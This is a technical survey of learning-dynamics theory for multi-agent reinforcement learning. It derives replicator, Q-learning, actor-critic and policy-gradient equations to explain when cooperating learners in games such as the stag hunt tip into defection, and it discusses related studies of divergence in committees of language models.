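# Predicting when learning agents tip from cooperation into defection: what the theory of learning dynamics can and cannot forecast

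## Learning agents, cooperation games and tipping points

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error at the same time in a shared environment, each from its own rewards. Each agent's actions keep changing the environment for the others. The agents may learn to cooperate or to defect (gain at the group's expense), and sometimes they keep adapting to one another and never settle. The outcome can depend on training settings that look like technical details. If the agents try random actions slightly more often, or give future rewards slightly less weight, a group that would have cooperated may end up defecting.

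Researchers from economics, physics, biology and computer science have tried to calculate these changes in advance. They replace the random learning process with deterministic equations, then look for the parameter values at which the equations' stable outcomes appear or disappear. Can such a calculation predict, before training, the parameter values at which cooperating learners will start to defect?

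Equations that describe learning are attractive partly because they need less computation than simulations. *Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) describes simulations of many learning agents as computationally demanding, very noisy and hard to interpret. Using equations, the researchers could follow learning from 250 random starting points for every value of a parameter and see the whole range of outcomes. However, their example is less realistic, with only two agents, an environment with two states, and no randomness in the learning itself. Forecasts from such equations therefore apply to an idealised learner, and running the actual algorithm is the way to check whether they hold for it too.

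### Two games

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard model of conflict between individual and joint interest. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below come from the survey *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015), with the row player's payoff listed first.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
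|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let y be the probability that the other player cooperates. Cooperating then earns 3y on average, and defecting earns 5y + (1 − y) = 1 + 4y. Defecting earns 1 + y more, which is positive for every value of y. A learner that drifts toward the action with the higher average payoff will therefore move toward defection from any starting point. Mutual defection is the only stable convention, although both players would earn three times as much if both cooperated. For cooperation to last between learners in this game, something not in the payoff table has to support it, such as a memory of earlier rounds that lets one player respond to the other's defection.

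Cooperation is easier to sustain in the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Cooperating means hunting the stag.

| Stag hunt | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here cooperating earns 4y and defecting earns 3y + 2(1 − y), which is 2 + y. Cooperating therefore earns 3y − 2 more than defecting, so it is the better choice only when y is above 2/3. (Bloembergen and colleagues' stag hunt has slightly different payoffs but the same tipping point.) A player who switches alone gets 3 instead of 4 if both were cooperating, and 0 instead of 2 if both were defecting. Both conventions are therefore stable, and which one a pair of learners reaches depends on where they start.

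### The learners and their settings

An independent learner is an agent that runs an algorithm designed for a single agent and treats the other learners as part of its environment. Any single-agent algorithm will do, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of agents. But as Bloembergen and colleagues explain, the proofs that such algorithms find the best policy (the best set of probabilities for choosing actions) assume an environment whose rules stay fixed, and here the environment changes as the other agents learn.

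Q-learning is the algorithm that most of this research examines. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. When it has acted, received a reward r and arrived in a new situation s′, it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new situation. The bracket is the prediction error, the gap between what the agent has just learned about the action's worth and what it had estimated. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap the agent closes at once. With α = 0.1, an estimate of 2 and an actual return of 4, the new estimate is 2.2.

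The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much a future reward counts now. A reward of 1 in every round forever is worth 10 to an agent with γ = 0.9 and 2 to an agent with γ = 0.5. When learners without memory repeat a single game, γ has no effect on which action is better, because their choices in one round don't change the situation in the next. γ matters when the agents' actions change something they will face later, such as a record of the last round or the condition of a shared fishery.

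An agent can turn its estimates into choices with the softmax (or Boltzmann) rule, which picks action a with a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/T). A higher temperature T makes the agent explore more. Suppose a stag hunter's partner always cooperates, so that cooperating is worth 4 and defecting 3. The hunter then cooperates more than 99.9 per cent of the time at T = 0.1, 73 per cent at T = 1 and about 52 per cent at T = 10. These probabilities depend only on the ratio of payoffs to temperature, so whether a temperature counts as high depends on the size of the payoffs.

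Exploration can bring cooperation down. At T = 1, each hunter cooperates 73 per cent of the time even with a partner who always cooperates. Against a partner who cooperates 73 per cent of the time, the advantage of cooperating shrinks from 1 to about 0.19, and a softmax chooser then cooperates 55 per cent of the time. That is below 2/3, so defection now has the higher payoff, and cooperation keeps falling until each hunter cooperates about one time in five. At T = 0.1, cooperation holds. The cooperative convention disappears at some temperature between these two, and forecasting the collapse requires finding that temperature.

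### Rest points, basins and tipping

The state of two learners in a stag hunt is the pair of probabilities with which they cooperate. The learning equations give the direction and speed at which each pair changes. A rest point is a pair that does not change, and it is stable if learners that start close to it return to it. Without exploration, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. There is also a rest point where both learners cooperate with probability 2/3, because both actions then have the same expected payoff, but it is unstable. Two learners that both start at 0.67 move to full cooperation, while two that both start at 0.66 move to full defection. The basin of attraction of an outcome is the set of starting points from which learning ends there. For learners that start alike, the basin of cooperation contains every starting probability above 2/3.

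If each player also receives a bonus b for defecting, whatever the other does, cooperation earns more than defection only if y exceeds (2 + b)/3. With b = 0.5, the edge of the basin moves from 0.67 to 0.83, and learners that already cooperate keep cooperating. At b = 1 the edge reaches 1 and the basin disappears. With any larger bonus, the learners end in defection however close to full cooperation they begin. This is a bifurcation, a change in the number or stability of the long-run outcomes as a parameter crosses a critical value. The rate of cooperation stays at 100 per cent all the way to the critical value, so an observer who watched only that rate would have no warning.

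Cutting the bonus back to 0.9 does not restore cooperation, because each learner now faces a partner that defects. Against such a partner, cooperating earns a higher reward than defecting only if b falls below −2, that is, if defecting carries a penalty of more than 2. Dynamicists call this failure to return hysteresis. Barfuss and colleagues found it in the learning equations for a shared-resource game. Agents tipped into cooperation as the discount factor rose past about 0.83, and when it fell again they kept cooperating until 0.7.

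They also found that learning slows near the edge of a basin and can look finished when it is not. Two of their learning paths appeared to have converged after about 180 steps, stayed there for over 200 more, and then left for opposite outcomes. Someone who stopped at step 300 would have wrongly concluded that the policy was stable.

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) give the usual definition of chaos, in which two paths that start a tiny distance δ apart separate roughly as δ·e^(λt), while the motion stays within bounds and never repeats. The number λ is the (largest) Lyapunov exponent, and a positive value indicates chaos. Measuring the starting point more precisely then helps very little, because a tenfold gain in precision adds only a fixed amount of time to the forecast. A chaotic system is sensitive to small differences all along its path, whereas a system with two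 stable outcomes is sensitive only at the boundary between their basins. Learning equations can produce all of these behaviours. In his contribution to *Perspectives on adaptive dynamical systems* by Sawicki, Berner and colleagues (2023), Barfuss reports convergence, endless cycles, chaos, and critical transitions with a slowdown at the tipping point.

### Three meanings of "phase transition"

Writers on learning agents use "phase transition" for three different things, and a forecast of one is no forecast of the others.

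Researchers most often use "tipping point" to mean a bifurcation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, defines this as the creation or destruction of a system's long-run outcomes when a parameter changes. It can happen with only two agents. Barfuss and colleagues use "bifurcation", "regime shift" and "phase transition" as synonyms and compare the tipping of learners to water freezing at 0 °C.

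In physics, a phase transition is perfectly sharp only in the limit of an infinitely large system. Freezing water comes close because it contains an astronomical number of molecules. In this stricter sense, a pair of learners has no phase transitions, though a population of thousands might. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yamaguchi, 2025) comes closer to meeting this condition. Yamaguchi used a deep-network form of Q-learning to train agents to reach a common goal on square grids, from 8 to 32 cells a side, and varied how densely the agents filled them. The agents coordinated reliably on small, sparse grids and jammed on large or crowded ones. Between these two regimes, coordination repeatedly formed and collapsed.

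The paper calls this "phase-transition-like", and the cautious wording is fair. The populations range from 2 to 288 agents, which is small for a claim about the limit of large populations. Yamaguchi sets the reference point of the phase map at the 60th percentile of the measured success and stability scores, so the boundaries would shift if the experiment covered other grids. The agents also share one network and one store of experience, which makes them less independent than the algorithm's name suggests.

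Sudden changes can also occur during a single training run. The best-known example is grokking, in which a network's error on new examples drops steeply long after its error on the training examples has levelled off. The drop comes with further training, without anyone changing a setting. Hammond and colleagues mention grokking in the same paragraph as bifurcations, which makes the two easy to confuse. Forecasting the setting at which learners tip involves bifurcations and abrupt changes in large populations, not grokking.

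### Instability as a risk

Hammond and colleagues count "destabilising dynamics" among seven factors that can lead groups of advanced AI agents into failure. Their main historical example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. According to later studies, trading algorithms did not start the crash but made it worse. In a phase transition, a small outside change, such as the arrival of some new agents, can abruptly switch the behaviour of the whole system, and tests on the safe side of the threshold may not reveal that it is near. For critical systems, Hammond and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, limiting the size and frequency of learning updates and the number of agents that interact. Setting such limits requires a rough idea of where the threshold lies. They concede that research has mostly studied destabilising dynamics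 in small, abstract games with simple learners.

Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that chaos occurs in a wide range of multi-agent learning models, but that to the best of their knowledge nobody had seen it in frontier AI systems. The closest thing to a counterexample since then comes from committees of language models. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had five models debate a policy choice for 20 rounds and state their preferences among three options in each round. With a small open model on their own hardware, exact reruns gave identical transcripts. When they reworded or reformatted the scenario without changing its meaning, the committees' preferences moved apart over the rounds, and the final recommendation often changed.

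They also measured how fast repeated runs of the same prompt diverge in commercial models, with the models' randomness set to its minimum. The distance between runs grew at a rate of 0.022 per round for five copies of GPT-4.1-mini without assigned roles, and 0.095 for a mixed committee that included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. At those rates, the distance grows by factors of about 1.5 and 5 over the 17 rounds measured.

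Shimao and colleagues call their measure "Lyapunov-style" and rightly say they do not claim chaos in the mathematical sense. Preferences among three options can differ only so much, so the distance cannot keep growing for long, and 20 rounds are too few to show much about the long run. The same divergence would appear in a system with a few stable decisions and a starting point near the boundary between their basins of attraction. Shimao and colleagues also note that the commercial runs are weaker evidence still, because those systems never repeat themselves exactly, even before debate begins.

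A follow-up by two of them supports a simple mechanism, in which small disturbances change the text when the two likeliest next words are almost tied. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) nudged the internal state of a small open model at such near-ties. The text changed within the next ten tokens (words or pieces of words) in 604 of 5,120 trials (12 per cent). When one word was clearly the likeliest, none of 2,560 nudges changed anything. They let 15 of the altered debates run to the end, and three reached a different decision. Jaca and colleagues do report signatures of chaos, but inside single models as they generate text.

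None of these models was learning, because their weights stayed fixed while the conversation grew. Hammond and colleagues distinguish such systems from adaptive ones, in which strategies change under a learning rule, so their statement still holds for chaos in the learning of frontier agents. However, sensitivity to trivial differences has now been recorded in groups of deployed models.

Other work finds collective behaviour more predictable. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) points to a series of experiments in which the behaviour of single agents was enough to predict the population's, mostly where every agent could interact with every other. In the model in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), each agent has a fixed hidden belief, and the group's final position falls within the range of those beliefs. This is compatible with the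 fragile committees, because that range can easily be wide enough to contain two different decisions.

Abrupt switching, rather than chaos, has appeared in an experiment with a model that was at the frontier at the time. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, placed 20 copies of Claude Opus 4.8 on a line of 16 positions, with a bonus for standing at one end and a competing reward that peaked near the other. Qian had registered a prediction that the group would shift smoothly as the two incentives changed. The prediction could not be tested, because it applies only to agents that stay spread out, and in all 72 runs they bunched together. At every setting where the bonus exceeded the peak of the competing reward, all eight runs ended exactly on the bonus position. Where the two incentives were comparable, the group could end at either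 one, depending on the random seed. Qian tested only nine combinations of incentives, too few to show how abrupt the switch is, and these agents too read payoffs from a prompt and adjusted to their neighbours without any training.

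## Turning a learning rule into an equation

Learning in a game is noisy because the agents draw their actions at random and each agent's reward depends on the others' actions. When every update is small, though, a policy barely changes over a few hundred rounds, and the noise in those rounds largely averages out. The average update that remains depends only on the payoffs and the agents' current policies, so it gives a deterministic equation.

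### Cross learning and the replicator equation

The simplest case is Cross learning, a rule from 1973 in which the agent stores only the probability p(a) of each action a and no value estimates. After playing a and receiving a reward r, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent raises p(a) by r(1 − p(a)) and cuts every other probability by the fraction r. An agent that cooperates with probability 0.5 and earns 0.6 by cooperating would raise that probability to 0.8. If it multiplied each change by a step size of 0.001, the probability would rise only to 0.5003.

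Now let r(a) be the expected reward of action a, given the other agents' current policies. With probability p(a) the agent plays a, and p(a) rises by r(a)(1 − p(a)) on average. With probability p(b) it plays some other action b, and p(a) falls by p(a)r(b). These changes add up to p(a)[r(a) − r̄], where r̄ is the agent's average reward under its own policy. As the steps shrink, the policy follows

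dp(a)/dt = p(a) [ r(a) − r̄ ]

Biologists call this the replicator equation. In biology, p(a) is the share of one type in a population, which grows in proportion to how far the type's fitness exceeds the average. Börgers and Sarin (1997) established the link to learning in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*. They gave conditions under which a simple reinforcement learner follows the replicator equation in continuous time, and found that a further effect, "probability matching", appears outside those conditions.

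With two actions, the equation reduces to dx/dt = x(1 − x)Δ(y), where x is the agent's probability of cooperating, y is the other agent's, and Δ(y) is the extra reward from cooperating. Δ(y) is 3y − 2 in the stag hunt and −(1 + y) in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Bloembergen and colleagues ran pairs of Cross learners with a step size of 0.001 in both kinds of game, and the learning paths lay on the equation's solution curves. But Cross learning has no exploration setting or discount factor, so only a change in the payoffs can tip it.

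### The Q-learning equation

Q-learning takes more work, because the agent adjusts value estimates and its policy follows from them. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, set out the derivation for a single game that the agents repeat without memory. The update is then

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α [ r − Q(a) ]

The equation omits the learning rule's term for future rewards, γ max Q. In a game with only one situation, that term adds the same amount to every action's target, and a softmax depends only on the differences between estimates.

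Suppose that each step lasts a short time δt, that the agent uses the average reward over that time, and that it closes a fraction α·δt of the gap instead of α. As δt shrinks to zero, the update becomes

dQ(a)/dt = α [ r(a) − Q(a) ]

so each estimate drifts toward the action's current expected reward. The softmax rule sets p(a) = exp(Q(a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(b)/T), where the sum runs over all actions b. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

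(1/p(a)) · dp(a)/dt = (1/T) [ dQ(a)/dt − Σ p(b) dQ(b)/dt ]

An action becomes more likely if its estimate rises faster than the average estimate. Substituting the drift of the estimates turns the right-hand side into

(α/T) [ r(a) − r̄ − (Q(a) − Q̄) ]

where Q̄ is the average estimate, weighted by the policy. The estimates are still there, but the softmax also works backwards. Since T ln p(a) equals Q(a) minus a term that is the same for all actions, Q(a) − Q̄ must equal T [ ln p(a) − Σ p(b) ln p(b) ]. The result is an equation in the policy alone:

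dp(a)/dt = (α/T) p(a) [ r(a) − r̄ ] − α p(a) [ ln p(a) − Σ p(b) ln p(b) ]

The first term is the replicator equation again. It represents exploitation, raising the probability of actions with above-average rewards. The second term represents exploration. It doesn't depend on rewards, and it shifts probability from common actions to rare ones. The quantity −Σ p(b) ln p(b) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of its randomness. On its own, the second term would raise the entropy until all actions were equally likely.

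For two actions the equation becomes

dx/dt = (α/T) x(1 − x) [ Δ(y) − T ln(x/(1 − x)) ]

If two stag hunters each cooperate 90 per cent of the time, cooperating earns each of them 0.7 more than defecting. The logarithm is about 2.2, so at T = 1 the bracket is 0.7 − 2.2 = −1.5 and cooperation falls. At T = 0.1, the bracket is 0.7 − 0.22 = 0.48 and cooperation rises.

The derivation assumes that the agent updates all its estimates at every step, but ordinary Q-learning updates only the estimate for the action the agent has just played.

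Tuyls and colleagues published this equation in 2003. Sato and Crutchfield (2002), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, independently derived the same form from a slightly different learner. Their agent adds each reward to a memory of past benefits, which decays at rate α. A second parameter, β, sets how strongly the memory affects the agent's choices. In their equation, β multiplies the replicator term and α multiplies the entropy term, so the ratio α/β corresponds to the temperature. If memory is perfect (α = 0) and the agents have the same β, the equation reduces to the replicator equation.

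The symbol α has a different meaning in each equation. In Sato and Crutchfield's, it is a rate of forgetting, and changing it changes the outcome of learning. In the Q-learning equation, it is the learning rate and multiplies both terms, so it disappears if time is measured in units of 1/α. A pair of agents with α = 0.01 and a pair with α = 0.001 follow the same curve to the same end, but the slower pair needs ten times as many steps. The equation therefore cannot forecast a transition caused by changing a learning rate that all agents share, even though Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, found that learners with a replicator limit can become chaotic when their steps are large.

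When two agents have different learning rates, rescaling time cannot remove both rates from the equation. The rest points stay the same, but one agent now moves faster than the other, which changes the path they follow. A pair that starts near the edge of a basin may therefore end up in a different one.

### Rest points as quantal response equilibria

The policy stops moving when the two terms balance. If every action has some probability, this requires r(a) − T ln p(a) to be the same for all actions, which means that

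p(a) = exp(r(a)/T) / Σ exp(r(b)/T)

This has the same form as the softmax rule the agent already uses, but with the true expected rewards in place of the agent's estimates. Those rewards depend on the other agents' policies, which must satisfy the same condition. A joint policy is a quantal response equilibrium when each agent's action probabilities are the softmax of its expected rewards, given the other agents' policies. Economists use this equilibrium to describe people who choose better actions more often than worse ones but still make mistakes.

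In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, two agents with the same temperature are at rest when x = 1/(1 + exp((1 + x)/T)). The left side rises with x and the right side falls, so there is exactly one solution. At T = 1 it is about 0.23. Exploration accounts for all of this cooperation, though an observer might suspect some reciprocity. In the stag hunt at T = 1, the only solution is about 0.20. At T = 0.1 there are three solutions, one very close to full cooperation, one very close to full defection, and an unstable one at about 0.69 that separates their basins. Without exploration, that boundary was at 0.67.

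A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Quantal response equilibria generally differ from Nash equilibria when the temperature T is positive, and at very high temperatures all actions are equally likely. Policies that play one action with certainty are also rest points of the equation, but Kianercy and Galstyan showed that they are unstable at any positive temperature. They are unstable because the logarithm grows without limit as an action's probability approaches zero, which always pushes the action back into use.

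Exploration also rules out cycling when there are two agents with two actions each. Kianercy and Galstyan rewrote the equations in terms of log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), and found that the area of any region of starting policies then shrinks at a constant rate equal to the sum of the two temperatures. A two-dimensional flow that shrinks every region cannot contain a closed orbit, so the policies always settle at a rest point. They suspected that the cycles reported in earlier work were actually slow convergence. In higher dimensions, shrinkage does not guarantee convergence. Sato and Crutchfield found cycles and chaos in rock-paper-scissors, where each agent has three actions, even though their equations also shrink every region.

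### Large batches and games with several states

The derivation so far covers one game that never changes. In a game with several states, such as a fishery that can be healthy or depleted, an action's value depends on the state it leads to and on how the agents will behave there. Researchers first modelled such games for networks of learning automata, simple learners that keep one policy for each state. According to Bloembergen and colleagues, the early equations switched abruptly between regions of the policy space and produced jumps that real learning paths lack. Later versions coupled the states directly and fitted the learning paths much better.

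Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2019), in *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, found a more systematic method, which separates the time scale of play from that of learning. The agents play K rounds with fixed policies and store what happens, then average the prediction errors for each action in each state before updating. As K goes to infinity, each sample average converges to an exact expectation by the law of large numbers. The method requires every state to keep recurring, whatever the agents do, because they get no new data about a state they never revisit.

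Combining the value update with the softmax gives the new policy. In each state s, the agent multiplies the old probability p(s, a) by exp((α/T)·D(s, a)) and rescales the results to sum to 1. For Q-learning the averaged prediction error is

D(s, a) = (1 − γ) R(s, a) + γ M(s, a) − T ln p(s, a)

R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward and M(s, a) is the expected value of the best action in the next state. The last term is the old value estimate, recovered from the policy by the same backwards step as before.

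Because the policies stay fixed within a batch, the values follow from a set of linear equations, one for each state. Each equation sets a state's value to (1 − γ) times its expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Suppose that under the current policies a healthy fishery yields a reward of 1 per round, a depleted one yields nothing, and the fishery switches between the two states with probability 0.1 each round. With γ = 0.9, the healthy state is then worth 0.68 and the depleted state 0.32. Since the policies determine the values, the values don't need to be separate variables, and the whole system is again a rule that turns the current policies into the next ones.

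The factor (1 − γ) expresses values as averages per round, whereas the usual Q-learning update uses totals, so when γ = 0.9, a temperature T of 1 applied to totals corresponds to 0.1 applied to averages. With averages, raising γ at a fixed T shrinks immediate rewards relative to T. Agents then become more patient and also choose more randomly between actions that differ only in immediate reward. Two studies that vary γ at a fixed temperature may therefore be different experiments if one uses averages and the other totals.

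Barfuss and colleagues derived corresponding rules for two other learners. SARSA, a relative of Q-learning, bases its update on the action the agent actually takes next, so its rule uses the average value of the next state where Q-learning uses the value of the best action. An actor-critic learner keeps its policy (the actor) separate from its estimates of how good each state is (the critic). In the batch limit, its prediction error has no T ln p(s, a) term, so nothing pulls the policy back toward randomness. Such learners tend to get stuck at the edges of the policy space, where one action has nearly all the probability.

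This method keeps time discrete, so the learning rate remains in the rule as the size of each jump, though within limits changing it still only rescales time. The 2019 paper left the comparison with the noisy algorithms to later work. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, report that the batch equations agree well with actual learning when a batch contains roughly 1,000 to 10,000 plays, but not when it is smaller. They also point out that in a single-state game, the continuous Q-learning equation is the continuous-time limit of the batch rule.

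### Actor-critic learning with an entropy bonus

Designers of actor-critic algorithms often restore exploration by adding a bonus for randomness to the reward. *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Learning in Stochastic Games* (Geng, Barfuss and colleagues, 2026) derives the equation for this case. Its agents maximise discounted rewards plus an entropy bonus of strength η. After a batch of play, the critic compares the reward and the value of the next state with its estimate for the current state. The difference, called the advantage, is positive when the action turned out better than expected. The critic then corrects its estimates at learning rate κ, and the actor shifts its policy at learning rate α.

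The derivation needs large batches and small learning rates, and α has to be much smaller than κ. The last condition gives the critic time to find the correct values for the current policies before those policies change. If the actor moved as fast as the critic, it would be improving its policy against values that belonged to earlier policies, and the equation would have to track the critic's errors as well. With the condition in place the critic drops out:

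dp(s, a)/dt = (α/T) p(s, a) { Q(s, a) − V(s) − η [ ln p(s, a) − Σ p(s, b) ln p(s, b) ] }

Here Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the agent's policy. In a game with one state, this equation is the Q-learning equation with η in place of T inside the brackets. The interior rest points are again quantal response equilibria, in which p(s, a) is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/η).

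In the actor-critic equation, the softmax temperature T appears only in the leading factor α/T, so it affects only the speed of learning. A designer who wants to move the system away from a tipping point therefore has to change η or γ. A critical temperature calculated for Q-learning does not apply to this system.

Geng and colleagues' update rule for the actor includes the derivative of ln p(s, a) with respect to the actor's score for that action, but their equation leaves this factor out. The equation therefore describes an actor that adds the advantage and the bonus directly to the score. With the full derivative, the rest points at positive η would generally not be exact quantal response equilibria. Their critic also estimates only rewards, so the agent's value estimates leave out the entropy bonuses it will collect in later states.

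Geng and colleagues compared simulated agents with the equation in a two-state version of matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Without the entropy bonus, the simulations stayed close to the equation at γ = 0 and γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.95, where the motion is chaotic, the simulations followed the equation at first and then drifted away. The agents stored their policies in a table with one entry per state and action. Geng and colleagues note that if a neural network represents the policy, the dynamics also depend on the network's architecture.

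### Policy gradient and ε-greedy exploration

Policy-gradient learners have no value estimates for individual actions. They keep a score for each action, turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax, and adjust the scores in the direction that raises expected reward. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, worked out the average motion for REINFORCE, the standard algorithm of this kind, in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma:

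dx/dt = 2α x²(1 − x)² ΔG

ΔG is the difference in total reward over an episode between cooperating and defecting. The replicator equation has x(1 − x) where this one has [x(1 − x)]². One factor of x(1 − x) comes from the gradient, which is small when the agent rarely tries one of its actions, and the other comes from converting scores into probabilities.

Softmax policy gradient moves the policy in the same direction as the replicator equation, but far more slowly when x is near 0 or 1. At x = 0.5 the replicator factor is 0.25 and the policy-gradient factor (including the 2) is 0.125, half as large. At x = 0.01 the policy-gradient factor is about 50 times smaller than the replicator factor. A learner that has almost stopped cooperating can therefore look settled for a very long time after the incentives have turned in favour of cooperation. With two learners, the different speeds can also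 shift the boundary between basins. Russell and colleagues credit Bernasconi and co-authors with formally connecting softmax policy gradient to the replicator equation.

Infinitesimal gradient ascent changes the probability directly and has no such factor. Bloembergen and colleagues give its equation for two actions as dx/dt = αΔ(y), with the policy kept between 0 and 1.

The ε-greedy rule doesn't give an equation in the policy alone, because the policy doesn't determine the agent's estimates. An ε-greedy agent picks the action with the highest estimate, except that with probability ε it picks one at random. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it cooperates with probability 0.95 if its estimate for cooperating is the higher one and 0.05 if it is the lower. Changes in the estimates have no effect on the policy until their order flips, and then the policy jumps.

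The estimates follow a piecewise equation. Suppose that two such agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma both rate cooperating higher. Against a partner who cooperates 95 per cent of the time, cooperating earns 2.85 on average and defecting earns 4.8. The estimates drift toward these values until the one for defecting is higher. If both agents then switch together, the expected rewards drop to 0.15 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting, and the estimates start drifting toward those values instead. Defecting still earns more, so the agents continue to favour it.

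Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010) modelled ε-greedy Q-learning as a hybrid dynamical system, which moves smoothly between sudden switches, and classified its behaviour in all games with two players and two actions. Kianercy and Galstyan treated that classification as the counterpart to their own for softmax learners. The rest points of ε-greedy learning are not quantal response equilibria, because the policy depends only on the sign of a payoff difference, not its size. A critical temperature therefore does not translate into a critical ε.

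### Which settings remain in the equation

A forecast can only cover settings that remain in the equation after the limit is taken. The table uses the two-action form where one exists.

| Learner | Limiting equation | Assumptions | Settings that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross learning, one state | dx/dt = x(1 − x)Δ | Tiny steps; rewards between 0 and 1 | None |
| Softmax Q-learning, one state | dx/dt = (α/T) x(1 − x)[Δ − T ln(x/(1 − x))] | Tiny steps; all estimates updated at every step | T; α affects only speed |
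| Batch Q-learning, several states | New p proportional to p·exp{(α/T)[(1 − γ)R + γM − T ln p]} | Unlimited batch; every state keeps recurring | T and γ; α as the size of each jump |
| Batch actor-critic, several states | As above, without T ln p and with the average next value for M | Unlimited batch; every state keeps recurring | γ; α/T as the size of each jump |
| Actor-critic with entropy bonus, several states | dp/dt = (α/T) p{Q − V − η[ln p − Σ p ln p]} | Large batch; tiny steps; critic much faster than actor | γ and η; α/T affects only speed |
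| Softmax policy gradient, repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | dx/dt = 2αx²(1 − x)²ΔG | Tiny steps; noise averaged out; γ = 1 | Episode length, through ΔG; α affects only speed |
| ε-greedy Q-learning, one state | dQ/dt = α(r − Q), where r jumps when an agent's preferred action changes | Tiny steps; all estimates updated at every step | ε; α affects only speed |

The discount factor drops out of the single-state Q-learning equation only if the agent updates all its estimates together, because otherwise the future term raises some more than others.

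### What the theorems guarantee

Mathematicians have studied how a noisy algorithm relates to its average equation for decades, under the name of stochastic approximation. With a constant learning rate α, a time τ in the equation corresponds to τ/α updates. A typical theorem shows that, for a fixed τ and tolerance, the probability that the algorithm strays from the equation's solution by more than the tolerance at any point in those τ/α updates goes to zero as α does. Bournez and Cohen state a result of this kind for a general class of stochastic learning algorithms in games. The theorem applies only to the average equation of the algorithm that the agents actually run, so it does not justify using the equation of a similar learner.

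Russell and colleagues add the noise back into their equation to show the size of the error. The variance of a single update is proportional to α². A unit of rescaled time contains 1/α updates, so the total variance over that time is proportional to α, and a learning rate 100 times smaller makes random deviations about ten times smaller. The learning rate therefore still affects how closely a single run follows the average motion, even though it no longer appears in the equation for that motion.

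The guarantee covers only a finite time, so the algorithm and the equation can still end up in different places. According to the equation, two stag hunters at T = 0.1 who have settled into cooperation will stay there forever. The real learners occasionally defect by chance, and with a constant learning rate, a long enough streak of these defections will eventually push them below the boundary at 0.69 and into defection. Smaller steps make such a streak much rarer but not impossible. A tipping point computed from the equation is therefore a forecast for runs that are long enough for the policies to settle but short enough that such a streak is unlikely.

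Stronger results need extra conditions. Ianni notes in *Learning Strict Nash Equilibrium Through Reinforcement* that the finite-time results can be extended to show that learning has a positive, though possibly small, chance of ending in any stable equilibrium of the replicator equation. For strict Nash equilibria, where any agent that deviates alone does worse, Ianni proves that the equation converges exponentially fast and that, from some time on, the learning process stays close to the equation's path with a probability near one. *Deep Learning to Collude*, by Possnig, shows that for a class of learners in repeated games that includes actor-critic algorithms, the stability of an equilibrium in the underlying equation determines whether learning can select it in the long run.

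Bauer, West and colleagues (2026), in *Mutation-bias learning*, started from the mathematics and designed learning rules to suit it. One of these rules is a small modification of Cross learning that follows a replicator equation with an added mutation term. For that rule, they proved that a stable rest point of the equation does imply convergence of the algorithm itself, randomness included.

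## The exploration rate at which cooperation collapses

Two stag hunters who learn by Q-learning can sustain cooperation at a temperature of T = 0.1 but not at T = 1. To find the temperature where cooperation disappears, one follows the rest points of the Q-learning equation as T rises and notes where their number drops. Kianercy and Galstyan did this for two-player, two-action games. They derived their thresholds from the equation and did not compare them with runs of the algorithm.

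### The rest-point equation

Let CD be the payoff to an agent that cooperates while its partner defects, and define CC, DC and DD in the same way, with the agent's own action first. If both agents have the same payoffs, the same temperature and the same probability x of cooperating, they are at rest when

ax + b = ln(x/(1 − x))

with a = (CC − CD − DC + DD)/T and b = (CD − DD)/T.

The left side is the extra reward from cooperating, measured in units of the temperature. It equals b when the partner always defects and a + b when the partner always cooperates. The right side is how strongly exploration pushes the agent toward choosing both actions equally often.

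The left side of the equation, plotted against x, is a straight line. The right side is a curve that rises from minus infinity at x = 0, through zero at x = 1/2, to plus infinity at x = 1, so the line must cross it at least once. Cooperation grows where the line is above the curve and shrinks where it is below. If the agents move together, a crossing is therefore stable when the line goes from above the curve to below it as x increases.

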